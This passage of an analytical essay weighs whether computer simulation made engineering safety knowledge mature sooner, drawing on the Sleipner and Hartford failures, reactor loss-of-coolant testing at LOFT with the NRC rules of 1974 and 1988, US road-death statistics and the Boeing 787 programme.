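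Lindberg records that the new base had extra safety margins and much more reinforcing steel. Norwegian Contractors and Statoil planned to build it in 19 months, and 700 to 800 people worked on it day and night. The crew fitted the deck in April 1993, and gas flowed that August.

The first base had taken about three years to design and build, with extensive use of software. The episode shows that simulation was not essential for a base of this kind. When the engineers no longer trusted it, they used more steel to make the second base safe, and that base floated. The episode does not show that hand design is faster, because the second team had an existing layout to start from and an emergency to justify the expense.

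According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, the same design firm had made the same mistake on Draugen, a platform that Norwegian Contractors was building for Shell. A faulty way of using a program can affect every structure that a firm designs with it, whereas a slip in a hand calculation usually affects only one. Shell stopped work on the base and ordered independent analyses. After about three months these agreed with the contractor's physical tests, and construction resumed. Shell's manager for the base said he had had "boundless confidence" in the contractor before this, but from then on Shell had independent experts test all the important conclusions.

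### The roof in Hartford

A finer mesh might have improved the Sleipner analysis, but it would not have prevented the roof collapse at the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut. The roof fell 25 metres to the arena floor at 4.19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, during a heavy snowfall. The building was empty, but some 5,000 people had watched basketball there a few hours earlier.

The Hartford Civic Center roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, measuring about 91 by 110 metres. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) explains that the engineers departed from normal practice in several ways to save money, and used advanced computer analysis to check whether the result was safe.

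Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* traces the main problem to the designers' assumption that braces held the top bars of the roof at their midpoints, leaving unsupported lengths of 4.57 metres. In the finished roof, the bars along the edges were in effect unbraced over their full 9.14 metres. A long bar under compression fails by buckling, bowing sideways as a plastic ruler does when you push its ends together. The force needed to buckle it is P = π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the length without sideways support. Doubling L therefore reduces the buckling force to a quarter.

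The computer model contained only the main bars, with the weight of the roof applied only where they met, and left out the smaller bracing members. A program can solve the equations for such a model perfectly and still not detect a weak brace, because the brace isn't in the model. Lev Zetlin Associates, the engineers who investigated for the city, concluded that a fuller model would have revealed the instability. They calculated that some of the outer bars were overloaded by 852%. The roof fell under about half the load it should have been able to carry.

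The builders had good evidence that the model was wrong. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors reported excessive sagging. After lifting it into place, the builders measured twice the computed deflection. The engineers replied that they expected such differences between theory and reality. Later a subcontractor could not fit the outside panels because the frame had bent too far, and the project manager told him to deal with it. In effect, the builders had run an unplanned validation test, and the engineers kept the model even though it failed. The carmakers' engineers in Thomke's data made the opposite and cheaper mistake of building extra prototypes because they distrusted their simulations.

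The Hartford collapse also had several causes. The designers had underestimated the weight of the frame by about a fifth. The city did not require its usual independent review of the design, and the construction manager refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work. Another investigating firm thought the bars had twisted rather than bowed, while a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a bad weld.

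### Why engineers expected such failures

Some people had predicted this. John Robinson, one of the founders of NAFEMS, said in the early 1970s that errors in programs and models were common, and that only time separated engineers from a "computer-aided catastrophe". He was promoting better practice in simulation, not opposing its use.

Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote several books about design failures, made the argument about margins most clearly in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985). In a passage quoted by Martin and Delatte, he points out that designers who calculated by hand could not practically refine every part, so their structures were somewhat extravagant and probably extra safe. A computer lets designers make every part as light as the rules allow, which leaves little room for mistakes in calculation, manufacture or construction. Petroski gave the Hartford roof as an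 example. The argument assumes that designers use the added accuracy to make structures lighter. Sleipner's designers had a strong reason to do so because the base had to float, but designers without that pressure can use the same program and keep the margin.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue more radically that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it represents what really happens. Mathematics can prove things because it works in a closed system, where the symbols mean only what we define them to mean. A model of groundwater is open because it needs numbers that nobody has measured everywhere, such as how easily water passes through each block of rock, and it rests on many further assumptions. If the model disagrees with a measurement, something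 is wrong, but the modeller may not be able to tell what. The modeller is in some ways worse off when the two agree, because a different model might have agreed as well, or two errors might have cancelled out.

They also object to the common practice of calibrating a model on one part of the data and checking it against the rest. The check usually fails, and the modeller adjusts the model again, which is only more calibration. They cite a review of five studies in which researchers checked groundwater models' predictions years later. None of the models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed unexpectedly.

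This may apply less to engineering models, which have fewer unknown inputs because engineers choose the shape and material of a wall, while nobody chooses the rock under a nuclear waste site. Oreskes and colleagues also allow that a model becomes more probable as it passes more tests of more varied kinds. That is close to what engineers mean by a validated range, so part of the dispute is about the word "validation". *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) found that different authors called validation essential, possible and impossible. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006), by two specialists in finite elements, takes a middle position, arguing that engineers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence but that validation is the bottleneck.

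By that standard, the mesh error on Sleipner was an avoidable failure of verification that a one-line formula would have exposed. The argument about open systems fits the shear formula and the Hartford braces better, since in both cases the arithmetic could be perfect and the description of the structure still wrong. NASA's engineers had a related problem in 2003, when they applied a model of debris damage to the space shuttle Columbia far outside the range in which the model had been tested.

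### What a few famous failures can prove

Wackers rejects the usual account of Sleipner. He argues that the design team made no error, in the sense that it broke no definite rule. The team optimised the design by the standards of the time, and the design passed the company's certified quality checks. Investigators start from a wreck and look for the mistake that must have caused it, which makes the mistake seem more obvious than it was. The companies also needed to find a cause quickly so they could rebuild, and the lawyers needed someone to hold liable.

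If Wackers is right, a competent team could follow the rules and still lose the platform, which strengthens the second view. But Sleipner and Hartford are famous because they failed. OGJ reported that Norwegian Contractors had carried out the same lowering operation on 11 earlier platforms without losing one. When an engineer sees an overloaded wall on the screen and thickens it, nobody holds an inquiry, so the failures that simulation prevented leave almost no record. A fair test would compare the failure rates of similar structures designed with and without simulation, which can't be done from a handful of disasters.

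Errors in models can stay hidden too. Shell learned of the mistake on Draugen only because Sleipner sank. Other structures designed with faulty calculations may still be standing because their designers left enough margin, or because the worst load has not yet come. The Hartford roof stood for five years before it collapsed under snow.

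## The case that experiments set the pace for reactor accident codes

The snow that brought down the Hartford roof tested its designers' model, but too late to prevent the collapse. Reactor engineers had no comparable failure to learn from, because no commercial plant had ever had the accident that worried them most, the sudden break of a large coolant pipe. They had to calculate what would happen, and checking the calculation meant building a reactor system and breaking it on purpose. If physical experiments limited how fast safety knowledge matured, as the third view holds, we should see that in the history of reactor safety.

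### What a reactor code has to predict

Most of the work concerned the pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid at around 300°C by holding it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The uranium fuel sits inside thousands of thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. If a main pipe breaks, the reactor enters a stage called blowdown, in which the pressure collapses, much of the water flashes into steam, and the mixture rushes out through the break. The chain reaction stops within a couple of seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing decay heat, and the heat already stored in the fuel flows into the cladding.

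Pumps and pressurised tanks then inject emergency water, which first fills the bottom of the vessel (refill) and then rises through the core until it has cooled every tube (reflood). In one scaled-down test described in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989), the tanks began injecting 17 seconds after the break and the water had reflooded the core by 55 seconds.

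The main measure is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that any part of any tube reaches. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the tube brittle. A brittle tube may shatter when the cold water arrives.

Two processes make the prediction hard. Once the cladding is hot enough, a layer of steam separates it from the water, and it loses heat much more slowly than a wet surface. The emergency water also has to flow down a ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall, called the downcomer, while steam rushes up the same gap and may sweep the water out of the break, which engineers call bypass. For processes like these, reactor codes rely on their fitted formulas, known as correlations. Each correlation holds only for a limited range of conditions, so a code made of them depends on experiments from the start.

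### A rule written before the big experiments

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on Semiscale, a small rig with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Most of the emergency water escaped through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The rig was so much smaller and simpler than a power plant that nobody could tell whether a real reactor would behave the same way. But the US Atomic Energy Commission was licensing plants based partly on calculations, and it held long public hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973.

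The rule that came out of the hearings took effect in January 1974. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) summarises its limits. The calculated peak cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C), and oxidation must not use up more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. Hydrogen production must stay below 1% of what the cladding could generate, and the core must keep a shape that water can cool for as long as it needs cooling.

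Appendix K prescribed how to do the calculation. It called for a conservative model, one built to err on the pessimistic side so that its errors should not hide a danger. Analysts had to assume 20% more decay heat than the standard figures gave and to treat much of the early emergency water as lost. Once a patch of cladding had dried out during blowdown, they could not assume it would return to ordinary boiling, however much water the code showed flowing past it.

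The hearings also determined where the research money went. *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States*, a late-1970s paper by Bennett, Tong and Murley of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counts some 47 kinds of initiating event in a plant's safety analysis. Of these, loss of coolant was getting the most attention, largely because of the hearings. The NRC, which had taken over reactor licensing, kept two versions of its codes, a pessimistic one for licensing and a best-estimate one meant to predict what would really happen. It planned to develop the codes on existing data and then check them against new data, mostly from integral tests, which are experiments on a whole system.

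By 1977 researchers in Idaho had used a code to estimate how pessimistic Appendix K was. When they removed five of its assumptions one after another, the calculated peak temperature during reflood fell by about 700°F (390°C). This was a rough version of the finding on which the NRC based a new rule in 1988. But in 1977 nobody had yet tested the more optimistic calculation by breaking a pipe on a system with a nuclear core.

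### What LOFT measured

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), also in Idaho, was a working 50-megawatt reactor built for tests in which it would lose its coolant. The government gave it this mission in May 1967, and it ran its first nuclear test in December 1978.

LOFT's designers scaled it by volume. The time a system takes to empty is roughly its volume divided by the rate at which water leaves. LOFT held 7.6 cubic metres of water and steam, against 347 in a commercial plant, so with a break about 45 times smaller, events should take about the same time. The designers could not shrink everything in proportion. LOFT's core was 1.68 metres tall, a little under half the usual height, and had 1,300 fuel rods, where a large plant has more than 39,000.

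Modro and colleagues write that the codes available when LOFT started up were too simple to calculate the complicated effects people expected, so the programme went forward in steps. The team first emptied the system with no nuclear core in it, then with the core installed but shut down. The first nuclear test, L2-2, ran at half power.

For the first few seconds of L2-2, the cladding heated up as predicted. At about 5.5 seconds the whole core began to cool, and water soon rewetted all the fuel, long before the emergency water could have done it. The cladding peaked at 516°C. No code had predicted this early quench, and nobody had seen it in an experiment.

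This happened because, at about 3.4 seconds, the water reaching the break was close to boiling, and a boiling mixture escapes much more slowly than cold water. The pumps on the unbroken side were still pushing in cooler water, so for a short time more entered the vessel than left it, and the excess rose through the core. The code had overestimated the flow out of the break by as much as 120 kilograms a second, so it predicted still water in the core when the water was actually moving upwards. Even before anyone knew that this kind of rewetting occurred, Appendix K had barred analysts from taking credit for it.

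The disagreement made people doubt the experiment as well. The temperature sensors, called thermocouples, were fixed to the outside of the fuel rods, where they could act as small cooling fins, so perhaps only the metal next to them had cooled. Other laboratories ran separate-effects tests, which isolate one process, on rods with and without external thermocouples. These tests showed that the quench was real, but that the thermocouples had lowered the measured peak somewhat. By 1989 researchers had still not settled how large a correction to apply.

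If the pumps had caused the quench, stopping them at once should prevent it. In test L2-5, the operators switched the pumps off within a second, after disconnecting the flywheels that normally keep them turning, and there was no early quench. They used a similar procedure at higher power in LP-LB-1.

| Test | Pumps | Highest measured temperature | How the calculation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 (1978) | Running | 516°C | Missed the early quench |
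| L2-3 (1979) | Running | 641°C | Missed it again; a revised calculation afterwards was about 70°C too high |
| L2-5 (1982) | Stopped at once | 804°C | Predicted 809°C, but much too early |
| LP-LB-1 | Stopped at once | 988°C | The code had a programming error; the corrected version was about 60°C too low |

The L2-5 prediction came very close to the measured peak, but the core reached that peak about 30 seconds into the test, much later than predicted. The code also missed water falling back into the top of the core and cooling it for a few seconds. Agreement on one number is weak evidence that the others are right, as with the two-element beam, whose deflection was right but whose stress was wrong by a sixth. The LP-LB-1 result is more worrying because even the corrected code, run after the test with the measured starting conditions, predicted milder conditions than the test produced.

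Still, the main finding was reassuring. In every large-break test, the cladding stayed well below 1,204°C and only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core. The LOFT results largely answered the question the Semiscale tests had raised about ten years earlier.

### Eleven teams and one small break

A code's record could reflect the skill of the people running it, so an international committee picked certain experiments as "standard problems" for many teams to calculate. *International Standard Problem 9 (LOFT Test L3-1) Preliminary Comparison Report* (Peterson, Polk and Sellars, 1981) compared calculations of a LOFT test by eleven participants using seven codes. The test had a small break, equivalent to about 2.5% of the area of a main pipe.

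The calculated pressures generally agreed with the measurements, but the calculated flow out of the break did not. Most participants calculated that the cladding would stay close to the boiling temperature of the water, which would mean that the core stayed cool, but four calculations showed the cladding heating up. Experienced teams working on the same well-documented test therefore disagreed about whether the fuel would overheat. This was a preliminary comparison from 1981, and the codes later improved, but it suggests that a single team's calculation was of little use at the time without an experiment to compare it with.

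### The 1988 rule and a formula known to be wrong

The NRC published its new rule in the Federal Register (1988) on 16 September. The rule kept the limits of 2,200°F and 17%. A plant's owner could now use a best-estimate model, but had to state the model's uncertainty and show a high probability, which the NRC took to mean 95%, of staying within the limits. Owners could also keep using Appendix K indefinitely.

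NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide to the new rule, says that a best-estimate formula should now run through the middle of the experimental data instead of along their pessimistic edge. Analysts should not normally use the formula outside the conditions under which it was developed or assessed, and if they do, they must count the extrapolation as part of the uncertainty.

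One member of the public objected that the NRC was acting only to save money and there was nothing wrong with large margins. The agency replied that the margins had served the public well in 1974, when people knew little about how emergency cooling would perform, but that they were now known to be very large. Keeping them used up effort that could improve safety elsewhere. The large margins also restricted how some plants could operate, and the new rule made modest increases in power possible.

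The old rule, Appendix K, listed a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow as acceptable for calculating how fast hot cladding loses heat. Later research showed that the formula overestimates the cooling under some conditions, so calculated cladding temperatures can be dangerously low. The heat leaving each square metre of cladding is q = h × (T − T₀), where T is the temperature of the cladding, T₀ is that of the coolant, and h is the heat transfer coefficient, which the formula supplies. For a given q, the cladding is hotter than the coolant by q/h. If the formula makes h 25% too high, cladding that is 500°C hotter than the coolant is calculated to be only 400°C hotter.

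The NRC took the formula off the list but let plants keep it in models it had already approved. It argued that those models were so pessimistic overall that they still overestimated the temperature, even with this one optimistic part. But if an owner changed the model in ways that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F (28°C) or more, it could no longer use the formula where it was known to be optimistic. Otherwise the owner could remove the pessimistic assumptions, keep the error and use the lower temperature to justify running the reactor harder.

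The same rule addresses errors that cancel out and make a model look more accurate than it is. An owner who finds errors in a model must add up their sizes, regardless of direction. If one error raised the calculated peak temperature by 40°F and another lowered it by 30°F, the total is 70°F, not 10°F. Because that exceeds the 50°F threshold, the owner has 30 days to report it.

The same strategy failed on Sleipner A, where a safety factor of 1.5 could not cover a true force nearly twice the calculated one, and the wall was also weaker than the designers thought. Unlike Sleipner's designers, the NRC had an estimate of how large its margin was, which came from comparing the licensing models with its own best-estimate codes. Those codes were credible because they had been checked against experiments at LOFT and the other rigs. In 1974 nobody could have known that the Dougall-Rohsenow error existed,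 or whether the margin was big enough to cover it.

### Putting a number on the uncertainty

The NRC and its contractors developed a method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) to show that owners could meet the new requirement. Boyack and colleagues worked through its 14 steps for a large break in a Westinghouse plant.

The team first chose the accident and the type of plant to study. Experts then listed everything that happens in such an accident and ranked it by importance, because measuring the uncertainty of every process would cost too much. The team froze the code so that improvements made partway through could not invalidate earlier steps, then checked whether it had a model for each important process. It had none for nitrogen dissolved in the water, for example.

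Next they compared the code with experiments on rigs of different sizes, to see whether its errors grew or shrank with scale. In the code, they divided the rigs and the plant into pieces in the same way, so that an error from a coarse grid would show up in both. For bypass they had tests on downcomers at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths, one-fifth and full size. The code let too much emergency water through to the bottom of the small vessels and too little through to the bottom of the full-size one, so correcting it using the small rigs alone would have made its full-size predictions worse.

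Finally, they ran the code for the plant 184 times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how well heat crosses the gap between fuel and cladding. They fitted a simple formula to the results and sampled it 50,000 times, which would have been impossible with the code itself. For the last and most uncertain part of the accident, this gave a 95% chance that the peak temperature would stay below 1,336°F. They then added a net 236°F to correct for things the sampling had left out. The largest correction, 160°F, was for a heat transfer formula that the code applied optimistically, and another 106°F was for steam that holds back the rising water. The final figure was 1,572°F (856°C), more than 600°F below the limit.

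The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' May 1988 letter, *Proposed Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in 10 CFR 50.46*, supported the new rule but pointed out that the team had demonstrated CSAU only for the blowdown peak and that reflood would be harder. In September the NRC acknowledged in the Federal Register that some reviewers doubted anyone could complete the demonstration successfully, but it went ahead. Boyack and colleagues answered part of that doubt in October, when they presented their reflood figures at a conference. A demonstration for the small break, on which the eleven teams had disagreed, was still to come.

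Harold Lewis, a member of the committee, had a more basic objection: he thought the method wrongly treated uncertainty as a probability distribution, misused the term "confidence limits" and needed professional statisticians. The demonstration gives some grounds for this. The team assumed that every value within an uncertain quantity's range was equally likely, because the literature gave no reason to assume otherwise, and used expert judgement to choose which quantities to vary. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects the experts' judgement. That hardly mattered with a margin of 600°F, but it would matter a great deal for a plant close to the limit.

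### Could the tests have managed without the codes?

There is a good case that simulation deserves more of the credit. LOFT was a test reactor with a core half the normal height, and Boyack and colleagues write that results from small rigs do not "transfer directly to the full-size plant". Because nobody is going to break a full-size reactor as a test, engineers need a code to apply what they learn on a rig to one. Experiments also cover very few cases. LOFT completed 44 in nine years, of which six were nuclear tests of a large break. At LOFT's overall rate, the 184 code runs that CSAU needed for one accident in one type of plant would have taken more than 37 years as experiments.

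Calculation helped the experimenters too. The LOFT team compared the computed and measured flows and found that the break flow was the main reason the code had failed to predict the quench. They also used their analysis of the pumps to design L2-5.

I find the first half of this argument convincing, but the downcomer tests limit it. The code was meant to extrapolate from small rigs to real plants, but its error at full scale was in the opposite direction from its error at small scale. The team learned this from a full-size rig, so although codes were indispensable for scaling, it still took a full-size experiment to show how well they scaled.

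### How much of the fourteen years went on testing

The two rules are 14 years and 8 months apart. Nearly five years passed before LOFT's first nuclear test, the nuclear tests took another six and a half, and the remaining three were spent mostly on drafting, consultation and CSAU. Meanwhile, the codes went through several generations. The LOFT team used one program to predict the first two nuclear tests, its successor for L2-5, and a different one, from Los Alamos, for the last large-break tests. After L2-3, analysts replaced the formula for the point at which cladding dries out, because the old one did not suit the low flows at which LOFT's fuel had rewetted. Codes and experiments advanced together, but programmers could rewrite a formula in far less time than it took to build a reactor and run loss-of-coolant tests in it.

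The 1977 study is the best evidence that testing set the pace. A code calculation had already shown that Appendix K was too pessimistic by hundreds of degrees, and faster computers would not have made that result more believable. The work that followed was mostly gathering evidence. NRC's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, which sets out the basis for the new rule, has 736 references.

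Other facts fit this case less well. The NRC accepted some best-estimate methods from 1983 and approved a largely best-estimate approach for General Electric's boiling-water reactors in 1985, so knowledge was coming into use before the rule changed. The NRC then changed the rule in 1988 without waiting for the full-size bypass tests to finish, because the one already completed had shown more margin than the small rigs had suggested. Some of the delay surely came from the ordinary workings of government. LOFT took more than eleven years from its new mission to its first nuclear test, and funding problems and changes of plan can delay such a project as easily as technical problems can. Testing probably accounts for most of the fourteen years, but nobody can say how many years a better-run programme would have saved.

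The effort may also have gone to the wrong accident. The NRC noted that a large break is so improbable that the choice of model has little effect on the risk to the public, and a small leak led to the damage at Three Mile Island in 1979. The large break became the industry's best-understood accident because the hearings had made it the priority and there was money for the test rigs.

### Fuel that has been in the reactor for years

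The experiments also set the conditions under which engineers could trust the codes, and one of those conditions was new fuel. Prassinos, Galusha and Engelman (1979), in *Experiment Data Report for LOFT Power Ascension Experiment L2-3*, record that the operators ran the reactor for at least 20 hours before the test, long enough to build up a realistic stock of radioactive products while using as little of the fuel as possible. Fuel in a power plant stays in the core for years, and owners would like to leave it there longer to reach a higher burnup (the energy drawn from each tonne of uranium). Boyack and colleagues listed higher burnup among the possible benefits of the 1988 rule.

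The 17% oxidation limit was based on tests of fresh cladding. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory later found that cladding that has absorbed hydrogen in service can turn brittle at lower levels of oxidation. Since 2006, tests at the Halden reactor in Norway and the Studsvik laboratory in Sweden have shown that high-burnup fuel pellets can crumble into fine fragments as they heat up, and that some fragments can escape if the cladding bursts.

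Researchers are now asking how well those tests represent an accident. Many of the tests heated the rod steadily at about 5°C a second. In LOFT's first nuclear test, the cladding heated at roughly 30°C a second and then cooled just as abruptly. Old fuel also produces less power than new fuel, so it might never get hot enough to crumble as the laboratory specimens did. A code can estimate the temperatures an old rod would reach, but researchers have to heat real pellets to find out what happens to them at those temperatures, and the Halden reactor shut down permanently in 2018.

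## Whether products became safer sooner

No commercial reactor has had the large pipe break that engineers spent so long modelling, so we can't tell from accident statistics whether the codes made reactors safer. Cars are the best place to look for an effect because they crash often enough to provide useful statistics. If simulation made safety knowledge mature sooner, road deaths should have fallen faster once carmakers were using it, or at least the cars themselves should have improved faster.

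### Road deaths per mile

The American figures go back to 1900. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives 36 deaths that year in about 100 million miles of driving. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* puts the rate at 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles in 1923 and 1.38 in 2023.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash, and its rates are a little lower. Its rate for 1994 is 1.73. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) shows that the rate hit a record low of 1.08 in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, and fell to 1.10 in 2025, when an estimated 36,640 people died. The newest rate, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic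 Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025.

Crash simulation became routine gradually. German carmakers first simulated a full-car crash in 1986, engineers were simulating side impacts and two-car collisions by 1992, and by about 2000 BMW considered its methods good enough to replace some physical tests. A car takes years to develop and then stays on the road for many more, so simulation could hardly have affected the national death rate before the 1990s.

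Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for NHTSA, makes a more useful comparison than the raw death rate by separating the risk of the vehicle from other causes. The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, from about 4.3 to 0.8 per 100 million miles. The risk of dying in the average vehicle, given the same driver, road and mileage, fell to 44% of its 1960 level, partly because people wore their seat belts more often. Other changes, such as safer roads, less drunk driving, better emergency medicine and a smaller share of young drivers, cut the death rate to 43% of what it would otherwise have been. Together, these brought the death rate down to 19% of its 1960 level (0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19).

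Kahane also gives both figures for 1983, shortly before the first full-car simulation, so the fall can be divided into two periods:

| Period | Total death rate | Risk from the vehicle | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1983 | down 56% | down 13% | down 49% |
| 1983 to 2012 | down 57% | down 49% | down 16% |

The total fell by about 3.5% a year in the first period and 2.9% a year in the second, so deaths did not fall faster after simulation arrived. But before 1983 the improvement came mostly from roads, drivers and medicine, and afterwards it came mostly from the vehicles. Someone who holds the first view could reasonably attribute that change to simulation, so it is important to know what the safer cars had that the older ones lacked.

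### What made the cars safer

Much of the change came from seat belts. The steepest improvement in the series came between 1984 and 1988, when American states began to require people to wear them. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988. The belts had been in the cars for years, and engineers had designed nearly all of those cars without full-car simulation. Anyone who compared safety before and after 1986 would credit simulation with the effect of the belt laws.

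To estimate how many lives each technology saved, Kahane starts from real deaths and removes the technologies from the car one at a time, newest first. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags. NHTSA had found in earlier studies that air bags cut the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3%, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Belts cut the risk by 42%, so without air bags or belts 879 would have died. The energy-absorbing steering column, which gives way when the driver's chest hits it, cuts the risk by 12.1%, so without any of the three 1,000 would have died. Together the three saved 619 lives, of which air bags saved 129.

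Repeating this for every kind of crash from 1960 to 2012 gives a total of 613,501 lives saved. The last column below is a judgement based on when each technology appeared and is not part of Kahane's estimate.

| Technology | Lives saved | Share | Could crash simulation have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% | Little; mainly in later refinements |
| Energy-absorbing steering | 79,989 | 13% | Hardly; a 1960s design |
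| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 7% | Yes, especially in later designs |
| Stronger door locks and hinges | 42,135 | 7% | Hardly; a 1960s design |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 6% | Only in the padding added from 1999 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | 5% | Yes, apart from the early door beams |
| All others | about 52,000 | 8% | Varies |

Air bags and side-impact protection, the two groups that simulation could most easily have influenced, account for about 12% of the lives saved. Their share grew as newer cars replaced older ones and reached 16% in 2012. Even these figures overstate simulation's contribution, because carmakers would surely have fitted air bags and strengthened doors without it. Kahane did not set out to measure how much better or earlier simulation made these features.

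The 12% may also be too low because Kahane removes the newest technology first, so air bags are credited only with saving people whom belts and steering columns would not have saved. If air bags came first in the calculation and worked equally well for everyone, they would be credited with saving 253 of the 1,000 drivers rather than 129. The total would still be 619, but more of it would be credited to the technology that simulation could have influenced.

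The larger problem is that Kahane counts only technologies that NHTSA had evaluated and found to save a statistically significant number of lives. The list leaves out much of what crash simulation is used for, deciding how the car's body should fold. NHTSA had not evaluated the improvements that carmakers made to raise their government frontal crash ratings once cars had air bags, or those prompted by side-impact ratings. It had only partly evaluated the effect of the insurance industry's offset tests, in which the barrier hits one side of the car's front. Carmakers made many of these changes while simulation was spreading.

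Any lives saved by such changes are counted in Kahane's "everything else", which fell by only 16% between 1983 and 2012. That fall also reflects less drunk driving, safer roads and better medicine, so a large hidden gain from better car bodies seems unlikely. But Kahane notes that other changes, such as a growing number of older drivers, raised the figure and may have hidden some of the improvement.

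Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) later examined the costs and benefits of federal safety standards from 1968 to 2019. NHTSA's announcement of the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over that period. This total is larger and covers more years, but it is for the standards, which carmakers could meet by simulating, crashing prototypes or both.

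### Why the death rate can't settle it

A car either has an air bag or it doesn't, so NHTSA can evaluate air bags by comparing cars built just before a model got them with cars built just after, adjusting for other differences. Simulation is harder to evaluate this way because engineers adopted it gradually, for one component and one kind of collision at a time, and a car designed with it may have the same equipment as one designed without it.

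To isolate the effect of simulation, a study would have to compare carmakers that adopted it at different times. It could check whether people survived crashes more often in early adopters' cars than in later adopters' cars of similar weight, with the same belts and air bags. Thomke's comparison of 72 car projects also used differences between companies, but it measured prototypes and development time rather than injuries.

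Such a study would still depend on a guess about what carmakers would have done without simulation. Kahane acknowledges the same difficulty with the estimate of 613,501 lives saved. If deaths had kept climbing towards 61,000 a year, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of those lives anyway. Without simulation, carmakers might likewise have crash-tested more prototypes or copied whichever competitor did best in the ratings.

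The total death rate can easily mislead. In 2025 it was slightly higher than in 2014, although carmakers were by then running thousands of simulations a week. The rise during the pandemic had little to do with how well car bodies were designed, so it doesn't show that simulation had stopped helping. The same caution applies to crediting simulation with the long fall before 2014.

Kahane compares the fall in vehicle risk with the fall in deaths from heart disease. Between 1960 and 2010, an American's risk of dying of heart disease between the ages of 60 and 70 fell by 65%, while the vehicle risk fell by 54%. Since about 1985 the two have fallen at much the same rate. The progress against heart disease came from drugs, surgery, changes in diet and better emergency care, and doctors could not test treatments by simulating patients the way engineers simulate cars. The two problems are too different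 for this to prove much, but cars did not improve so fast that simulation is needed to explain it.

The steering column is stronger evidence against a large effect. It saved more lives than any other technology on the list except belts, and carmakers introduced it some twenty years before anyone simulated a whole car. One could argue that the 1960s offered easy gains, such as replacing a rigid column that could crush the driver's chest, and that later gains were harder to find. In a side impact, for example, only the door and a small gap separate the driver from the other car, so the details of the structure matter more. Simulation probably helped most with such problems. Its contribution would then be real but fairly small beside that of belts. On these figures, it could be anything from negligible to perhaps a tenth of the total.

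### Whether whole programmes became shorter

Simulation might also have shortened product development. Boeing is a good case to check because it tested far fewer wings for the 787 than for the 767.

Boeing launched the 767 in July 1978 and delivered the first one to an airline in August 1982, four years and one month later. The 787 took seven years and five months, from its launch in April 2004 to its first airline delivery in September 2011.

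Most of the extra time had nothing to do with aerodynamics. Boeing had given much more of the work to suppliers around the world, and some of them sent it unfinished sections of the aircraft. Boeing also ran short of fasteners, a strike stopped production for about two months in 2008, and an electrical fire on a test aircraft interrupted flight testing in 2010. The wings and fuselage were mostly carbon-fibre composite, which no one had used so extensively on an airliner of that size. In 2009, however, Boeing postponed the first flight because a test on a full-size airframe showed more strain where the wings join the body than its engineers' model had predicted.

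Boeing's original plan for the 787 is more informative than the delays. The company meant to deliver the first aircraft in May 2008, four years and one month after launch, the same time the 767 had taken. Its managers knew how much wind tunnel work CFD could save, yet they did not plan a shorter programme. Amdahl's law, the formula for serial and parallel work that Ball used in his talk, would predict this if choosing the wing's shape took up only a small part of the schedule and tooling, production and certification took up the rest. But the 787 was also a more ambitious aircraft, so finishing it in the same time would have been a gain. Two aircraft aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they don't support the claim that simulation made whole programmes shorter.

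### More power from the same reactor

If simulation gave engineers better knowledge without clearly reducing harm or development time, some of the benefit may have gone into higher output. Nuclear power is the clearest example, because owners who want to run a reactor at higher power have to explain to the regulator why it is safe.

Appendix K, the American rule for emergency cooling calculations, required analysts to assume the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when a pipe broke. The extra 2% allowed for error in measuring the power. Operators calculate the power by multiplying the flow of water into the part of the plant where it boils by the heat each kilogram picks up there, so a 1% error in the flow causes an error of about 1% in the power. Most plants measured the flow from the drop in pressure at a narrow point in the pipe. In the 1990s some owners proposed a more accurate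 meter that times pulses of sound travelling through the water.

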